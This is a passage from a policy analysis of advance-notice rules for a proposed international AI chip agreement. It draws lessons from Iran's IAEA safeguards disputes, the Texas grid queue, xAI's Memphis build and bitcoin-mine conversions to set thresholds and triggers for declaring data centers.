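In August 2025, France, Germany and Britain triggered the return of the old Security Council resolutions, including the 2010 order on modified Code 3.1, and the resolutions took effect again on 27 September. Iran, China and Russia dispute the three countries' right to do this. The IAEA demands that Iran apply modified Code 3.1 and, in the European view, so does the Security Council. Iran rejects both demands.

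A chip agreement could solve this by making the notice rule inseparable from the rest. A Party that wanted to stop giving notice would have to withdraw from the whole agreement, with six months' warning, and keep reporting until it left. The risk is that the Party might leave. After Iran dropped the modified rule in 2021, it said it would continue to apply its safeguards agreement in full, and inspectors could still visit its declared plants until the attacks of June 2025. If Iran had been forced to choose between keeping the whole agreement and leaving it, the IAEA might have lost those visits four years earlier.

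A better compromise would be an automatic penalty for stopping early notice. For example, the verification body could gain the right to visit any large building site in Party A at 48 hours' notice until Party A resumed reporting. Party A would then gain less by withholding notice, and inspectors could recover some of the lost information. This would work only if Party A still let the inspectors in.

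### Changes inside an existing plant

An operator can also change what an existing plant does. Under Article 45 of its safeguards agreement, Iran must report any modification that matters for safeguards early enough for the IAEA to adjust its checks. Iran's withdrawal from modified Code 3.1 did not affect this duty, because the safeguards agreement is a ratified treaty.

Iran twice gave the IAEA too little warning. In February 2010, Iran raised its enrichment level from 5% to as much as 20%. Operators had already started feeding uranium into the centrifuges by the time inspectors reached Natanz with new procedures.

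In the second case, in January 2023, Iran changed the connections between two cascades (groups of centrifuges joined by pipes) at Fordow without telling the IAEA. These connections affect how highly the machines can enrich uranium. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, reported that running the cascades differently from the declared design was contrary to the safeguards agreement. Iran then updated its design information and accepted more frequent and more intensive checks. The IAEA was also asking about particles at Fordow enriched to as much as 83.7%, close to the 90% usual for weapons, and later considered that question resolved.

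A list of centrifuges would not have revealed the change at Fordow, because the machines were the same. A chip register can miss changes in the same way. Suppose two halls at one of Party A's sites each hold 25,000 H100-equivalents and do separate work. If the operator joins them with a fast network, they can train one much larger model together, but the number of chips, their serial numbers and the site's address all stay the same.

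Party A's declaration should describe which groups of chips can work together, and the operator should give perhaps 30 days' notice before linking large groups. Operators also reroute networks for maintenance, so the rule would need a time-limited exception for temporary links.

### Notice without access at Isfahan

On 12 June 2025, the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement for the first time since 2005. The finding concerned undeclared nuclear material. Iran announced the same day that it would launch a new enrichment plant in a secure location, and it told the IAEA by letter that it intended to establish the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant. It did not enclose the design information, which it said inspectors could examine at the facility.

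Inspectors planned to go the next day. Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June, and the IAEA canceled the visit.

Iran's offer to show the documents on site suggests that some of the plant already existed. If so, Iran sent the letter well after deciding to build, and it would have been late under modified Code 3.1. It could still have been on time under the 1976 text, depending on when Iran expected to bring in uranium.

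No inspector has seen the plant since. In a confidential report of 13 November 2026, which Reuters saw, the IAEA wrote that it did not know the plant's exact location, its status or whether it held nuclear material. It was also "increasingly concerned" that Iran had not let it inspect the site or examine the design, according to the Cyprus Mail (2026). Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network at Isfahan, which Israel and the United States attacked in June 2025. Grossi said in March 2026 that the IAEA believed a significant amount of Iran's most highly enriched uranium was in the same tunnels.

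Five days after the report, Grossi told the press that Iran now refused to let inspectors return without a wider political agreement, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, had said that Iran would allow no access until its conditions were met and the war had ended permanently. He also suspected that the IAEA wanted to inspect the damaged sites to find out how well American weapons had worked. Grossi has proposed "gradual, technical steps" toward a return, as quoted in JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material since June* (2026), and does not think they should have to wait for a political deal.

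No wording of the rule could have made the visit of 13 June possible. But if Iran had sent coordinates and drawings with its letter, the IAEA would at least have known where the plant was supposed to be, and could have compared later satellite images with the plans. A chip agreement should not count a notice as meeting the deadline until the Party has supplied the coordinates, a site plan, the expected power supply and the owner's name.

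The right to visit should begin when the notice arrives, regardless of how much has been built or whether any chips are present. A first visit within 14 days would let inspectors check that the building matches the plans while changes are still cheap.

Some governments will object that a list of coordinates could help an enemy choose targets. The attacks on Iran give them a strong reason to worry, since data centers are large, fixed and hard to protect. Yet Epoch AI already tracks dozens of the largest sites, so the notice would reveal little about where those are. The concern is more serious for small, military or underground sites, so the verification body could keep their coordinates confidential and give the other Parties only the region and planned capacity.

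A chip agreement also needs a rule for sites damaged in war. Iran argues that its safeguards agreement has no provisions for wartime, while the IAEA maintains that Iran must send it a special report without delay on the bombed facilities and the nuclear material in them. A chip agreement could settle this in advance by requiring a Party to report, within 30 days of an attack, which chips survived and where they are. If a site was too dangerous to enter, the agreement could extend the deadline for visits, but the Party would still have to send the report.

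## Deciding when a planned data center must be announced

Modified Code 3.1 covers nuclear facilities of every size, which is practical because few countries build more than a handful. The world has at least ten thousand data centers, so an AI agreement must also set a minimum size for notice. The trigger threshold combines the size of a planned site with the stage it has reached.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues does not require Parties to announce a data center before building it. Its Articles V to VII require them to register their chip clusters, give 14 days' notice before moving chips and accept continuous checks on how the chips are used. Inspectors might therefore first hear of a new site when chips were about to leave for it. At OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, Oracle began delivering racks in June 2025, about a year after builders started clearing the land.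 The first building was fully running by late September, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. The 14-day rule would have given inspectors about four months to prepare for a building with 127,000 H100-equivalents.

Early notice would also protect developers. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any monitored cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. It also calls on Parties to keep AI chips apart from most other computers. A company would want to know whether its site met these conditions before it started building.

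### Measuring the size of a site

Negotiators could measure a planned site by its power, computing capacity, floor area or cost. Governments and researchers have used or proposed very different limits.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100-equivalents partly because hobbyists rarely own that many and a lower limit would be harder to enforce. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of where checks on AI agreements stop working, lists two other proposals. Andrea Miotti and colleagues would require a license for computing capacity above 10^17 operations a second, and Anthony Aguirre above 10^18.

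The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, groups new electricity customers of 75 MW or more into a single study, according to Texas Energy Report's *PUC Approves ERCOT’s Batch Zero Process for Connecting Large Electricity Users* (2026). The European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive also sets a power threshold, above which data centers must report their energy use. Those reports cover existing sites, so they would come too late to serve as advance notice.

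The table converts these limits at Party A's rate of 1 kW per H100-equivalent. Costs assume $44 million per megawatt, based on Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for large AI data centers, including their chips.

| Limit | H100-equivalents | Power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | 16 | 0.016 MW | $0.7 million |
| License proposed by Miotti and colleagues | about 50 | 0.05 MW | $2 million |
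| License proposed by Aguirre | about 500 | 0.5 MW | $22 million |
| Size that satellites find reliably | 10,000 | 10 MW | $440 million |
| Texas grid study | 75,000 | 75 MW | $3.3 billion |

Power is the most practical measure for a site that has not been built yet. Developers usually arrange it before they choose their chips, and it leaves records with utilities and equipment suppliers. But each generation of chips does more computing per watt. Abilene has about 1,240 H100-equivalents for each megawatt its computing equipment can draw. A second Stargate campus, in Shackelford County, should have about 2,590, based on the figures in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*. A 10 MW limit would therefore exempt a site of 12,000 H100-equivalents if it used Abilene's chips, and one of almost 26,000 if it used Shackelford's.

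A limit in dollars has the same weakness. Each H100-equivalent cost about $31,000 at Abilene and should cost under $15,000 at Shackelford. Companies can also divide a project's costs among several budgets.

Floor area is a worse guide. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a 10 MW data center fits into roughly 2,000 square meters, and many supermarkets are that large.

The agreement is mainly concerned with computing capacity, but even the developer may not know a planned site's capacity until it orders the chips. Epoch AI's estimate for Shackelford fell from 4.2 million H100-equivalents in April 2026 to 3.6 million in July. The agreement could therefore base the limit for planned sites on power, recalculating it each year as the power that 10,000 H100-equivalents of the newest chips would need. With Shackelford's chips, the limit would be about 4 MW of computing equipment instead of 10 MW.

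### What a high limit would miss

The 10 MW figure for satellites comes from software that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognize data centers in images. In its test, the software found every data center above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW.

The software's results fit what is known about cooling. A 10 MW data center usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look odd next to a small building. Only 3% of American commercial buildings with up to 18,500 square meters of floor space have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. At 1 MW, operators can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels. At 0.1 MW, the whole facility fits inside a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

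Electricity records have a similar limit. A utility would notice a customer that drew 10 MW day and night, but paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw power this way. US officials have identified 137 such mines.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10 MW figure rests on a single open study and that intelligence agencies may do better. Deliberate hiding makes detection harder, and they conclude that nobody could confidently rule out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

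If the agreement adopted the Texas limit of 75 MW, Party A could add a full year's growth, a million H100-equivalents, at 14 sites of about 71 MW without announcing any of them. Satellite images would probably show the buildings, but other governments would have to guess what was inside and when it would start operating. With a 10 MW limit, Party A would need more than 100 unannounced sites to add the same amount.

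A much lower limit would require many more notices. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide exceed 10 MW, while somewhere from 10,000 to 30,000 exceed 0.1 MW. Most of these do little or no AI work. In a year, Party A could build at most 100 new sites of 10 MW, but 1,000 of 1 MW.

If the size limit for notice were low, a government could ignore it with little risk of detection, which is a reason to set the limit at a size satellites can detect. But other governments cannot find small sites for themselves, so there is also a reason to require notice of them. A reasonable compromise would require a separate notice for each planned site of 10 MW or more and a yearly list of planned sites between 1 and 10 MW. If a utility bill or a former employee later revealed a site missing from the list, the government would have to explain why its list was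 false.

### From cleared land to working chips

Abilene and Shackelford have some of the clearest dated records in Epoch AI's data.

| Stage | Time before the first building runs | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Investment decision | Rarely public | Nothing until the company announces the project |
| Land purchase | At least 16 months at Abilene | Property records, which may name only a holding company |
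| Grid request | About four years on average in the US | The total size of the queue |
| Building permit | Varies by place | Plans and expected completion dates |
| Ground-breaking | 16 months at Abilene, about 24 at Shackelford | Cleared land and foundations |
| Chip delivery | About three months at Abilene | Little, unless a company announces it |
| Power-on | None | Finished cooling equipment and full parking lots |

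The four-year wait for power comes from a 2026 survey by the property company JLL. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) compares that wait with the 18 to 24 months it takes to build the shell. Stages can also happen out of order. Abilene's first substation dates from 2022, two years before anyone cleared land for the data center.

Ground-breaking is the earliest stage that outsiders can check. Low-resolution satellite images are available roughly every three days in clear weather, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* describes leveled building plots, water basins and a large solar array at Stargate's New Mexico site in June 2026, about two years before expected completion. The large American sites in Epoch AI's data took from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race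 to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026).

Outsiders are much worse at telling when the chips start running. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation. In April 2026 it halved its estimate of Abilene's working capacity, from 0.6 to 0.3 GW, after Oracle posted a lower figure, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. A notice from the government would add the most information about these last months.

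A project's purpose may also become public late. Vantage announced its Shackelford campus in August 2025, the month land clearing began. The link to Oracle and OpenAI became public only in October, according to w.media's *Vantage Data Centers breaks ground on data center campus in Texas*. If notice were due only once a site had an AI customer, the government could have waited two months for notice while construction went ahead. The rule should therefore cover any large data center, whatever its owner plans to run there.

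Failure rates are harder to estimate than dates. SynMax, a company that tracks construction, reports that nearly 600 projects were once scheduled to open in 2026 and that only about 200 now seem likely to do so. Many of the other 400 are probably delayed rather than cancelled. AI Directory, an industry website, counts at least 25 cancellations in 2025 and puts the failure rate of heavily contested projects at nearly 40%.

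Few large projects seem to be cancelled once construction is under way, but their intended user can change. OpenAI planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW and then withdrew, and Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW. A notice should therefore be tied to the site, and the government should update the user's name when it changes.

These dates support requiring notice once there is a firm power contract, a building permit or ground-breaking, whichever comes first. All three leave dated evidence. At Abilene, this rule would have given inspectors at least 16 months' notice.

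### What happened in the Texas grid queue

Requiring an announcement when a developer asks to connect to the grid would cause problems, as experience in Texas shows. The advantages of this trigger are that the request can come years before construction and that the utility keeps a record of it.

The highest demand the Texas grid has ever met is 85.5 GW. By early 2026, its operator, ERCOT, had requests for 233 GW from large customers, nearly four times the total 14 months before, according to BIC Magazine's *Texas grid sees 233 GW in data center requests*. The total passed 438 GW in June, nearly 89% of it from data centers, and reached an estimated 474 GW in August. Governor Greg Abbott called for an audit of every data center in the queue, and ERCOT delayed its first group study, according to Walton (2026), *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*.

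Most of these projects will never be built. According to Texas Public Radio's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* (2026), a company could join the queue by filling out a form, and some applicants had not begun to finance or design a data center. Others applied at several locations and planned to build at the best one. When the queue stood at 233 GW, developers had submitted no technical studies for about 128 GW, and only around 7.5 GW had connected.

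If an AI agreement required notice at this stage, the data-center requests in one American state's June queue would come to about 390 million H100-equivalents at Party A's rate. That is nearly 20 times Epoch AI's estimate for the whole world at the end of 2025.

Inspectors would also struggle to plan their work. ERCOT used to study each request separately, but new requests often made a study out of date before it was finished. An ERCOT vice president called this a "study doom loop", as quoted in KEDT's *ERCOT to update planning process for connecting data centers, other large loads* (2026). A verification body that assigned staff and equipment to each request would have the same problem.

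An early trigger could even help a government cheat. Suppose Party A filed 100 requests but meant to build at only three of the sites. Inspectors would not know which three to watch, and if they found a half-built data center at any of the 100, they could not complain that it was unannounced.

Using the grid request as the trigger would also miss some of the largest sites. At least three of the seven Stargate sites will use their own gas plants, and Shackelford will run on one. Facilities not connected to the Texas grid generally fall outside ERCOT's process.

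Texas has tried to identify which projects are real. A state law requires large customers to pay a $100,000 fee and disclose duplicate requests. The fee is about 0.002% of the cost of a 100 MW data center, so it will deter only the least serious applicants. ERCOT limited its first group study to projects that already had land and financing. *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (Patel, 2026) reports that, under the August audit, the state could refuse a connection to projects that did not disclose their owners and finances. Texas asked for this information after hundreds of gigawatts had joined the queue. An AI agreement should require the owner's name and a list of alternative sites from the start.

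### Three existing rules on advance notice

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a government to declare a new facility for Schedule 1 chemicals at least 180 days before the facility begins operating. The rule exempts laboratories that make less than 100 grams of these chemicals a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes.

The Vienna Document, a set of military transparency rules that European and North American governments last updated in 2011, also combines a deadline with a size limit. A state must give 42 days' notice of an exercise with at least 9,000 troops and must invite observers if there are 13,000 or more. Under the European Union's AI Act, the deadline instead depends on when a developer knows that its model has passed or will pass a limit. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model passes 10^25 operations of training, or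 after learning that it will.

Abilene's first building, which began work around 26 September 2025, shows how much the starting point matters.

| Timing rule | Latest date for notice | State of the site on that date |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days before operation | 30 March 2025 | Ten months into construction |
| 42 days before operation | 15 August 2025 | Oracle already delivering racks |
| Two weeks after the developer knows | 14 June 2024 | Two weeks into land clearing |

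The last row holds only if the developer knew the project's size by the time it cleared the land. The AI Act's approach gives the longest warning, but it depends on proving what someone knew, which is the difficulty the IAEA had with Iran. A rule that counts back from the start of operation also has the loophole for finished but empty buildings that weakened Iran's 180-day rule.

The Vienna Document shows the risk of relying on size limits. Before the Zapad exercise of September 2017, Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops, 300 short of the number that would have obliged them to invite observers. Several Western governments believed the real total was several times higher. Part of the dispute was over whether to count other exercises that Russia was holding at the same time and treated as separate. The document also waives the 42 days' notice if the troops themselves get no warning, and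 Russia has held large surprise exercises under that exception.

A data-center rule would encourage the same behavior. If Party A announced nothing and satellites showed a cluster of new buildings that each drew about 9 MW, the verification body should treat the pattern as a reason to visit. The agreement should also have no exception for urgent construction, because a developer in a hurry can still file a notice on the day it breaks ground.

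### One campus or twelve small buildings

Suppose Party A plans 100 MW of new capacity, and any site above 10 MW must be announced. A single 100 MW campus would need a notice. If Party A instead put up twelve 8 MW buildings at separate sites, it would have 96 MW, or about 96,000 H100-equivalents, and none of the buildings would need a notice. Each building could perform 10^24 operations in about 17 hours at peak speed.

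Negotiators can prevent this by adding up the sizes of buildings, but they have to decide which buildings to count together. The table shows the size that inspectors would count under three possible rules.

| Party A's plan | Add up by owner | Add up by grid connection | Add up by network link |
|---|---|---|---|
| One campus | 100 MW | 100 MW | 100 MW |
| Twelve buildings in different towns, one owner, no link | 96 MW | 8 MW | 8 MW |
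| Twelve owners, one substation, no link | 8 MW | 96 MW | 8 MW |
| Twelve owners in different towns, fast link | 8 MW | 8 MW | 96 MW |
| Twelve owners in different towns, link added later | 8 MW | 8 MW | 8 MW, then 96 MW |

Adding up by owner is hard when several companies share a site. At Abilene, Crusoe put up the buildings, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Crusoe is also Microsoft's partner on the site next door, so the two sites would count as one if grouped by builder but not if grouped by chip owner. Oracle also owns the chips planned for Shackelford, 20 km away, where Vantage is the developer. Epoch AI treats buildings as one data center if they have the same chip owner or operator and are less than about 10 km apart. That is sensible for a database, but a Party could avoid such a rule by spacing its buildings 11 km apart.

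Grid connections are harder to disguise because a substation is large and has its own paperwork. A rule based on them fails when each building generates its own power or connects to the grid at a different place.

The network link comes closest to the real concern, which is whether the chips can train one model together. The draft by Scher and colleagues already forbids owners of small chip stocks from networking them into a larger cluster. But satellite images don't show fiber cables, and an operator can connect buildings long after construction. Scher and Thiergart also expect progress in distributed training, which spreads one training run over many sites, to let groups of around 5,000 chips combine for a large run. Each of Party A's 8 MW buildings would hold more chips than that.

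The safest rule would apply all three tests and use the largest total. It should also count everything begun within three years, or a developer could avoid filing by building one campus in 8 MW phases. An honest cloud company with forty 1 MW sites in forty cities would have to file, but a single notice listing forty addresses is little work. To get an exemption, the company could accept a cap on the data rate between its buildings, low enough to prevent training one model across them, and let inspectors check the equipment.

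None of the tests would catch twelve separate owners who link their buildings later. The transfer notices would be the last safeguard, because the verification body would see twelve similar orders, each for about 8,000 H100-equivalents, going to twelve new addresses.

### Filing in stages and in confidence

Companies will object that notice gives away their plans. A rival that learned of a project early could bid for the same land or reserve the local power supply, and opponents could organize sooner. By the time of ground-breaking, though, there is much less to protect. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes finding sites through company announcements, news reports and social media posts. The secrets that remain are mostly the customer, the type of chip and the opening date.

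The agreement could therefore ask for more detail as a project becomes more certain.

| Stage | Deadline | What the government files |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | Yearly, once a developer has land and financing | Region, expected power and any alternative sites |
| Firm | 14 days after a power contract or permit, and no later than ground-breaking | Coordinates, site plan, power supply and owner |
| Fitting out | 60 days before the first chips arrive | Chip types and numbers, network links and opening date |

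The verification body would keep all three filings confidential and give other Parties only the region and capacity of firm projects. For the planned stage, a government that did not trust the verification body could deposit a sealed file and allow it to be opened at ground-breaking. Inspectors would have less time to prepare, but the file would show what the government had known and when.

Some governments will still refuse to tell a rival's inspectors where they intend to build data centers, particularly military ones. The agreement could let a Party skip the planned stage for a fixed share of its new capacity, perhaps 5%. It should always require the firm stage, because otherwise inspectors would learn of a building only when it was ready for chips.

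Speculative projects are less of a problem under this scheme. If Party A listed 60 planned sites and built a third of them, roughly the share that SynMax now expects to open on time, the verification body would receive 20 detailed filings and would not need to visit the other 40 sites. Planned entries could expire after a year unless the government renewed them, and cancellations would carry no penalty, since developers drop projects for ordinary reasons.

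Inspectors should keep the coordinates of firm projects that a Party cancels. If Party A cancels a 50 MW site after breaking ground and later images show a new roof and cooling towers, the verification body should be able to visit the site under the original notice.

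## Noticing when an industrial site becomes an AI data center

Under the rule for new sites, notice is due when a company signs a firm power contract, gets a building permit or breaks ground. A company that moves into a working cryptocurrency mine may not need to do any of these, because the site already has a building and a grid connection, and its power contract may be years old. From outside, the only change may be new cooling equipment and a row of backup generators. Cooling equipment is a weaker clue here than at a new site, because a large mine already has some.

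Site conversion means turning a building that already has power into an AI data center. The site's address and outline can stay the same while its use changes, as with Iran's changes inside Fordow in 2023.

### What stays and what has to change

Cryptocurrency mines are the most common candidates for conversion. Their owners use machines to compete at solving number puzzles, and earn new coins, mostly bitcoin, when they win. One mine can hold 10,000 to 20,000 machines, and the largest hold about 100,000, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024). An AI company wants the site for its power, because bitcoin machines use chips designed only for mining and cannot train an AI model.

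| Part of the site | What happens in a conversion | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Land and building | Usually stay | Nothing |
| Grid connection | Stays at a large mine; a factory may need much more power | New substations or gas generators |
| Old machines | Leave within weeks | Trucks and a drop in power use |
| Floors | Stay if they can carry the new racks | Nothing |
| Power distribution | Needs new cabling, batteries and backup supplies | Generators beside the building |
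| Cooling | Usually changes from air to liquid | New coolers or cooling towers |
| Network | Almost entirely new | Nothing |
| AI chips | Arrive last | Trucks |

Power distribution needs work because AI customers generally don't tolerate the interruptions that miners do. In Texas, some miners earn money by switching off when demand for electricity peaks. A training run can stop when part of its hardware fails, so AI customers pay for backup. The mining company Riot Platforms has agreed to supply an AI customer with a Tier 3 data center, where staff can service any part without a shutdown. Hut 8, another miner, describes its Vega mine in Texas as Tier I, the most basic grade.

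The network is new because mining machines work almost independently, unlike chips training one model. One standard design connects 8,192 AI chips with 292 large switches.

A factory that once held heavy machinery may have floors that can carry server racks without much work. Some cryptocurrency miners, though, keep their machines in stacked shipping containers. A developer who took over such a site would probably have to put up a building, so the ordinary rule on ground-breaking would apply.

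Cooling varies most between mines. The Vega mine, a single building with 205 MW of power, has had racks and liquid cooling piped directly to the chips since it opened in June 2025, according to Hut 8 (2025). The company intended the design to make mining halls more like AI halls. Converting a mine like this could cause very little change visible in satellite images.

### Memphis in 122 days

In the best-known fast conversion, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, filled a former Electrolux appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, with 100,000 H100 chips in 2024 and called the cluster Colossus. On 2 September, Musk wrote that his team had brought it online that weekend, 122 days after starting (Fortune, 2024). NVIDIA, which supplied the chips and the network, also gives 122 days and says training began 19 days after the first rack arrived.

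Both companies had reason to advertise their speed, and neither gave a starting day in its statement. Counting back 122 days from 1 September gives 2 May, but according to Fortune, xAI didn't choose the site until June. The 122 days may therefore include planning and equipment orders from before xAI chose a building, in which case the conversion itself took three months or less.

Electrolux closed the factory in 2020. It had about 73,000 square meters of floor space, according to *Designing xAI’s First Supercomputer Facility*, a page by the architects, Gresham Smith. It had only about 15 MW of power when xAI found it, according to *xAI's Memphis Colossus*, a post by Introl, which installs data-center hardware. Introl also reports that builders had quoted Musk 18 to 24 months for a new data center.

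Power was the slowest part. The local utilities approved 150 MW at first and planned another 150 MW later, according to Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories*. Some of the early supply came through an existing substation and some through a new one, and xAI ran gas generators on site while the grid work was under way. xAI then doubled the cluster to about 200,000 chips in roughly 92 days.

If a chip agreement had copied the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule for new Schedule 1 facilities and required notice 180 days before operation, the notice for Memphis would have been due on 5 March 2024. That was 58 days before the project began and about three months before xAI chose the site. xAI could have complied only by opening 58 days later than it did. At $500,000 for 16 H100s and a useful life of four years, that delay would have wasted about $120 million of the chips' value.

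A rule based only on chip deliveries would have had the opposite problem. If training began on 1 September, the first rack would have arrived around 13 August, and inspectors would have received a 14-day transfer notice at the end of July. They would have had about a month to prepare for a cluster the size of two average Party A sites.

Property records might have offered an earlier clue. *The Factory That Changed Everything*, in the newsletter infrastructureresearch, reports that a holding company called Phoenix LLC bought the factory for $35 million in December 2023 without announcing it. If so, the sale came about nine months before the cluster opened, though the buyer's name did not suggest a link to AI.

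xAI has since repeated the method. In January 2026, officials in Mississippi announced that it would spend more than $20 billion on a data center in an existing building in Southaven, just south of Memphis, and expected it to begin operating in February. A verification body that relied on public announcements would have had about a month's warning. At a second Memphis site, xAI's schedule for reaching 200 MW was six months, compared with around 15 months for similar clusters by other companies, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*.

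### Mining companies that have signed AI leases

By early 2024, EIA had identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States and could estimate the maximum power use of 101 of them. The total was 10,275 MW, an average of about 100 MW each. At Party A's rate of 1 kW per H100-equivalent, those 101 sites could power about 10 million H100-equivalents, two-thirds of what Epoch AI estimates the world had in late 2025. Most of the sites will never become AI data centers, and the chips to fill them all don't exist, but they already have grid connections on this scale.

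Bitcoin miners have a strong reason to convert their sites. The reward for mining a block of bitcoin transactions halves about every four years, most recently in April 2024, and the price of bitcoin has been in a slump since October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Trump family-backed American Bitcoin to receive up to $460 million*. Conversions are therefore likely to come in waves, when mining pays badly and AI companies are short of power.

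The table lists recent deals at sites that mining companies already operate. "IT" means power for the computing equipment, excluding cooling and other loads.

| Company and site | Power | Customer | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hut 8, probably Vega, Texas | about 200 MW in total | Unnamed developer of frontier AI models | Building work complete in April–June 2027 |
| Riot, Rockdale, Texas | 191 MW IT | Unnamed; reportedly Anthropic | About 96 MW by December 2027, the rest by June 2028 |
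| Riot, Rockdale, Texas | 50 MW IT | The chipmaker AMD | 25 MW delivered, 25 MW under construction |
| CleanSpark, Sandersville, Georgia | 175 MW IT | Unnamed global technology group | From October–December 2027 |

The Riot figures come from Money Morning's *A Bitcoin Miner Just Locked a $9.1 Billion AI Lease* (2026), and the CleanSpark figures come from Crypto Valley Journal's *CleanSpark secures USD 6.6 billion AI data center lease*. CleanSpark's tenant has also signed a letter of intent covering sites in Texas with up to 885 MW of existing and planned power.

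Hut 8's deal is the newest and has the shortest schedule. It was announced on 1 December 2026, according to The Block's *Hut 8 signs 18-year, $7.2 billion data center lease* (2026), so the work should take four to seven months. Hut 8 signed a lease in May 2026 for Beacon Point, a new campus it is developing in Texas, and expects to deliver the first hall there in July–September 2027, at least 14 months later, according to The Next Web's *Hut 8 signs a 15-year, $9.8bn lease for the first phase*.

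Clearing the old machines is a small part of the work. On 27 November, Hut 8 told American Bitcoin, a mining company it majority-owns, to vacate about 200 MW of space. American Bitcoin has 30 days to remove its equipment, or up to 45 if needed, and longer only if both companies agree, according to Coin Insider's *American Bitcoin Signs Up to $460.7M Hut 8 Site Buyout*. The machines should be gone by 11 January 2027.

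Hut 8 did not name the site of its AI lease. Protos' *Hut 8 serves 'removal notice' to Trump-linked American Bitcoin* infers that the vacated site is very likely Vega and points out that the lease covers the same amount of power. Outsiders can make that inference because both companies are publicly traded and must disclose large contracts. A private or state-owned mine in another country would leave much less evidence, and even in this case, the public does not know who the tenant is.

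Rockdale shows that a site can change use more than once. In 2024, EIA described two large cryptocurrency mines at the site of a former aluminum smelter, and their operators estimated that each could need up to 500 MW. Smelters use a lot of electricity, so the land suited mining after the smelter closed. Riot is now moving part of its campus there to AI. A government that had recorded the site's use only once, while the smelter was running, would still have it listed as a smelter.

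Power stations can also host data centers. EIA followed five small plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania whose output rose sharply from 2021, after cryptocurrency miners moved in. An increasing share of the electricity went straight to the miners without reaching the grid. EIA could see this because American power plants report how much they generate and how much they use on site. Parties to a chip agreement could be asked to report the same data.

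### What one 300 MW mine could hold

Suppose Party A correctly declares that its 300 MW mine holds no AI chips. At 1 kW per H100-equivalent, the site could house up to about 300,000 of them. That is 30% of Party A's declared stock, or the combined stock of six of its average sites. At their peak 16-bit rate, the chips could perform 10^24 operations, the limit proposed by Scher and colleagues, in just under an hour.

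The number of chips the mine could hold depends on their type. It would hold about 214,000 H100s, which need about 1.4 kW of site power each. With Google's TPU v6e, it could hold the equivalent of about 375,000 H100s.

Party A expects to add a million H100-equivalents in a year, and three or four such mines could house them all without any new buildings. Under a rule that covered only construction, Party A could then double its compute in a year without declaring a new site.

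Party A would still have to get 300,000 H100-equivalents to put in the hall. If the chips came from declared factories and sites, the transfer notices would show where they were going, so the main loss would be time to prepare. But if Party A had never registered the chips, the notices would not reveal them, and the mine would be a ready-made place to run them.

### Notice of a change of use

Negotiators could also require notice from any owner who changes what a building is used for, as the draft British rules would for nuclear facilities. As with new sites, the trigger should be a dated document, such as a lease to an AI customer, an instruction to remove the old machines or a request for more power.

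If Hut 8 signed its lease on the day it announced the deal and had 14 days to report it, notice would be due by 15 December 2026, 107 to 197 days before construction ends. At Memphis, the same rule would have given about 50 to 110 days' notice, depending on whether the 14 days ran from the start of the project in May or from xAI's choice of the site in June.

The duty to report falls on people outside the AI industry, such as a warehouse owner with a new tenant, who may never have heard of the agreement. A government would therefore need to write the duty into the building permits and power contracts that such owners already deal with. The owner of the building should file the notice, because it holds the lease and knows the address. In the Hut 8 deal, the owner, the departing miner and the incoming AI developer are three different companies.

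The rule is weakest when a company or a government converts a building it already owns. There may be no lease and, if the site already has enough power, no new utility contract. Officials could then claim they had decided on the conversion just the week before.

Partial conversions also need a rule. Riot has delivered 25 MW to AMD, has another 25 MW under construction and plans to add 191 MW in stages. Notice should be due when a site's total planned AI capacity passes 10 MW, the same threshold as for new sites. The register should then list the AI and non-AI power separately.

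### A standing list of powered sites

A Party could also declare sites that could be converted into AI data centers. The list would cover sites with at least 10 MW of power and no AI chips, and give each site's location, owner, current use, maximum power and type of cooling. Omitting factories in full production, whose power is already in use, would make the list much shorter. Mines, closed factories and sites with power contracts far above their needs would stay on it.

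The US experience suggests that even listing cryptocurrency mines would be difficult. EIA assembled its 137 sites from news articles, company reports, internet searches and replies to letters from members of Congress, and it had both location and capacity for only 52. In January 2024, it obtained emergency approval for a mandatory monthly survey, but it withdrew the survey on 1 March as part of a settlement with bitcoin companies that had sued, according to Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026). By April 2026, EIA had not tried again to survey the miners, but it had started three voluntary pilot studies of data centers and planned a mandatory survey later. A government that wanted to declare its convertible sites would probably need a new law first.

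The minimum size for listing would matter at least as much here as it does for new buildings. The Memphis factory had 15 MW of power, so it would barely have qualified for a list that started at 10 MW and would have been left off one that started at the Texas minimum of 75 MW. Utilities should therefore report any large increase in a listed site's power supply.

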